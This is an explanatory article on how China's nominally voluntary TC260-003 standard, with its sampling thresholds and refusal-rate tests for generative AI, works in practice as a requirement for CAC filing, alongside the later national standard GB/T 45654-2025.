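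Technical bodies in many countries have overlapping roles for practical reasons, since the people who know how to test a product are often best able to write the test. The label is voluntary. Manufacturers have until 20 December to comment on both texts, so they can raise objections to the guide with the CAC as well as the secretariat. The 2023 draft of TC260-003, by contrast, told providers to assess their services against every requirement before filing with the regulator.

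## How does a non-binding document become a requirement for AI providers?

In the final text of TC260-003, TC260 kept the instruction that companies filing a generative AI service should assess it by the methods in Chapter 9 and submit the report. TC260 cannot enforce this instruction, but it matters because providers need the CAC to accept their filing, and until SAMR and the SAC issued the national standard in April 2025, TC260-003 was the only finished official text that explained in any detail what an acceptable service looked like.

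### From Article 17 to a filing number

The Interim Measures cover services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not research or in-house use. Article 17 adds duties for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on deepfakes use the same test, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* says the test generally covers all generative AI products open to the public.

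Article 17 requires the provider to carry out a security assessment under the relevant national regulations and to file its algorithm under the 2022 rules, as Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. Both duties are law, but they don't quite describe what a chatbot maker goes through today. The 2022 rules let a provider file its algorithm up to ten working days after the service starts, but the CAC also runs a separate filing for generative AI services, which companies complete before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result a "dual filing" requirement. ChinaTalk describes the algorithm filing as largely a formality and the generative AI filing as much harder, since the authorities test the model directly over several rounds.

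The CAC says it conducts the generative AI filing under the Interim Measures, but Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing. The regulator's practice therefore goes further than the article's wording, even without TC260-003.

Article 17 is also vague about the assessment. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had issued rules on security assessments for internet services in 2018, but those rules have no tests for training data or a model's answers. When TC260-003 came out, Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described the criteria for the Article 17 assessment as still ambiguous, and TC260-003 as the only fairly detailed standard for it. The link between the assessment and TC260-003 appears in TC260-003 itself, which refers to "basic safety requirements that providers must follow". A standards committee cannot create that obligation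 by writing it down, so it needed the regulator to use the document.

A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes how the filing works. A company gets the form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own service and submits the results with test accounts. Some accounts have the company's additional content controls and others do not, so the testers can see what the model produces without those controls. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model based on the office's feedback and resubmits. If it passes, the CAC reviews the documents and the technology itself, then either issues a filing number or makes the company start a new filing.

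The Guangzhou guide does not name TC260-003, but it calls for a safety assessment report, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. TC260-003 has detailed requirements for all four. A company could prepare these documents without reading TC260-003, but it would have to guess what the reviewers wanted.

Apps that directly call a model already on file have an easier procedure, called registration, with the local internet office. In Guangzhou, they do not have to submit a safety assessment report, but the assessment itself is still required. Yicai's *公安部网安局* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau said companies offering such apps to the public must complete both registration and a safety assessment themselves.

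The boundary between registration and filing is unclear for companies that modify a model. *企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), by two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, says that an app usually stays on the registration route if a company writes prompts or connects the model to its own documents. Substantial retraining may require a new filing, but the public rules set no threshold.

### What a provider has to test

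TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical services. A piece of training data or a model's answer passes if it contains none of the 31.

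The provider must check each data source against the 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" material, both before and after collecting from it. It must then filter the data it keeps and test samples from the whole collection.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass | 160 |
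| Training data, checked with keywords, classifiers and similar tools | 10% of all the data | At least 98% pass | 2% of the sample |
| Model's answers, in three separate tests: by people, by keywords and by classifier | 1,000 questions in each test | At least 90% pass | 100 in each test |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

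In the first test, at least 3,840 of the 4,000 sampled items (96%) must pass, so at most 160 may fail. Because the sample is random, a provider needs somewhat cleaner data than this to be likely to pass. If exactly 4% of the whole collection were bad, the provider would pass only about half the time. If 3.5% were bad, it would expect 140 failures and pass about 96% of the time.

This test is also stricter than the limit for individual sources. A source with 4.5% bad material is acceptable by itself, but a collection made up only of such sources would produce about 180 failures in the sample. The provider would have to filter out some of the bad material to pass.

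The provider builds the banks of test questions. The main bank should have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so the provider can choose how to distribute the other 870. For the refusal tests, the provider must also have two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive would fail.

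The authorities have apparently asked for many more test questions than TC260-003 describes. A Wall Street Journal article of July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. The Journal's sources were people familiar with the matter, so the figures may not apply to every filing. If they are roughly right, a company that built only the question banks in TC260-003 would have had at most a tenth of the questions the regulator wanted.

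The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. It marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons. If it does the work in-house, at least three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

Failing a provision does not automatically end the filing. A provider can use a different measure if it explains the measure in detail and proves that it has the same safety effect. It can also admit that its measures fell short and describe how it plans to fix them. In both cases, the provision still counts as "does not conform", and the overall conclusion is that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not say whether this is enough for filing, which leaves the decision to the regulator.

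### Which text applies now

GB/T 45654-2025 has been in effect since 1 November 2025. Its introduction describes it as supporting "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation", so SAMR and the SAC clearly expected the authorities to use it for filings. It is less certain whether it has formally replaced TC260-003 for that purpose. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, cites only the Interim Measures, and the Guangzhou guide mentions neither GB/T 45654-2025 nor TC260-003. A company has to ask its provincial office which text the reviewers use.

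The choice between the two texts hardly matters for the tests of a model's answers, because both have the same main pass marks. It could matter a great deal to a company building on a foreign open model that is not on file in China, since only TC260-003 forbids doing so.

Press coverage can make the new standard sound more binding than it is. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in December 2025 said that Beijing had "formalized rules" in November under which chatbots must pass an ideological test before release. The date and description fit GB/T 45654-2025, which is legally a recommendation. Companies that have to file still face the test, but the obligation comes from the filing system rather than from the standard.

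That system has grown quickly. The CAC reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. These totals were up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). The CAC's totals include only successes, so they don't show how many services failed a test or how many companies gave up.

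### Other ways a voluntary text gains force

Certification is the clearest case of a practice guide becoming compulsory for some companies. TC260's secretariat published its guide on certifying cross-border transfers of personal data in June 2022. That November, SAMR and the CAC issued certification rules requiring applicants that transfer data abroad to comply with the guide, which they cited by number, TC260-PG-20222A. A company could avoid the guide by using another legal route for data exports, such as the CAC's standard contract.

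A regulator can also use a recommended standard to judge a company's conduct. The best-known example involves GB/T 35273, TC260's standard on personal information security, which has been under revision since June 2026. In January 2018, the payment service Alipay offered users a summary of their spending over the past year, with a box already ticked to accept the terms of its credit-scoring affiliate. The CAC summoned both companies and told them that their handling of personal information went against the spirit of the standard, even though it was not binding and would not take effect until May.

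The government eventually made the requirements for labeling AI-generated content mandatory. The secretariat's 2023 practice guide, TC260-PG-20233A, described how to add visible and hidden labels. The draft of TC260-003 cited this guide, but the final text instead refers to "relevant national regulations as well as national standards". The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, and a CAC regulation on labeling both took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers who had followed the guide had already done some of the work, but they still had to check their labels against the new standard.

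The April 2026 rules for the voluntary cybersecurity label on consumer products allow technical documents to serve as the basis for a label, which could give these documents another use. This label is separate from the labeling of AI content.

### Is TC260-003 binding in practice?

Lawyers and analysts often treat TC260-003 almost as a rule. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) calls it a "key reference" for companies that want to register with the CAC, and says authorities use such standards when they interpret and enforce regulations. Geopolitechs accepts that the document is not legally enforceable, but distinguishes standards that promote good industry practice from those that a regulator asks for, and places TC260-003 in the second group. It says these standards are often provisional, but companies widely follow them because they know the regulator supports them. CSET's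 introduction to the translation of TC260-003 goes further and refers to processes that Chinese AI companies "must adopt".

On the formal view, which follows from work by Chen and by Chen and Liu on the legal force of standards, only the underlying law is binding. Article 21 of the Interim Measures sets penalties for violating the Measures, including an order to suspend the service, but none for missing a pass mark in TC260-003. TC260-003 also supports this view because it allows alternative measures, so a provider may depart from its methods and still argue that the service is safe.

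The formal view is right that a company cannot be punished just for departing from TC260-003, but a company that has not launched yet needs a filing number, and the officials who decide on it also run their own tests. If the company uses an alternative measure, it has to prove that the measure works, and its report will still show that it only partially meets the requirements. Following TC260-003 is usually easier, so it is fair to call the document a requirement in practice for filing.

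Even full compliance does not guarantee acceptance or protect a provider later. The larger question banks the Journal reported suggest that officials can require more than the document specifies. Yicai reports that the public security ministry's bureau describes filing as "an entry procedure, not proof of safety".

Recent enforcement does not settle the dispute, because it has mostly concerned whether companies filed at all. Zhu and Lü describe a company that added a filed model to its own app and assumed that it needed no separate procedure. The local internet office disagreed and told the company to correct this. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, and one priority of its first phase was services that had failed to file or register. In that phase, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Because this total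 includes other kinds of violation, it does not show how many services were unfiled. Nor does it show how many would have failed TC260-003's tests.

Private companies can also enforce the entry rules. Xie and Zhao recount that on 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. It told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. An app can therefore lose access to users without any official decision about whether it meets a standard.

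A provider could test TC260-003's force by filing properly, missing one of the pass marks and challenging the consequences. The filing procedure makes such a challenge less likely because a company that fails can adjust its model and try again, which is usually faster than a legal dispute with the regulator whose approval it needs.

The law could make the position clearer by citing the standards it relies on. Xi and Liu's *网络安全法律引用标准* (2026) found that China's cybersecurity laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules cite few standards, most of them mandatory. Some provisions refer in general terms to standards that do not exist or do not fit, so the provisions have no effect. Others cite a dated version that is superseded when the standard changes, or an undated standard that is not ready in time. The wording is often too vague to show what kind of standard the law means or who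 should write it.

Xi and Liu recommend clearer wording, better public catalogs of standards and, where possible, direct citation without a date, so that the law follows each new version. The 2022 certification rules came close to this, since they generally required the latest version of the guide. Undated citation would not have fully solved the problem for generative AI, because GB/T 45654-2025 is a new document with a new number. A regulation that cited TC260-003 without a date would still have referred to the old text, including its ban on unfiled foundation models, until the CAC amended the regulation.
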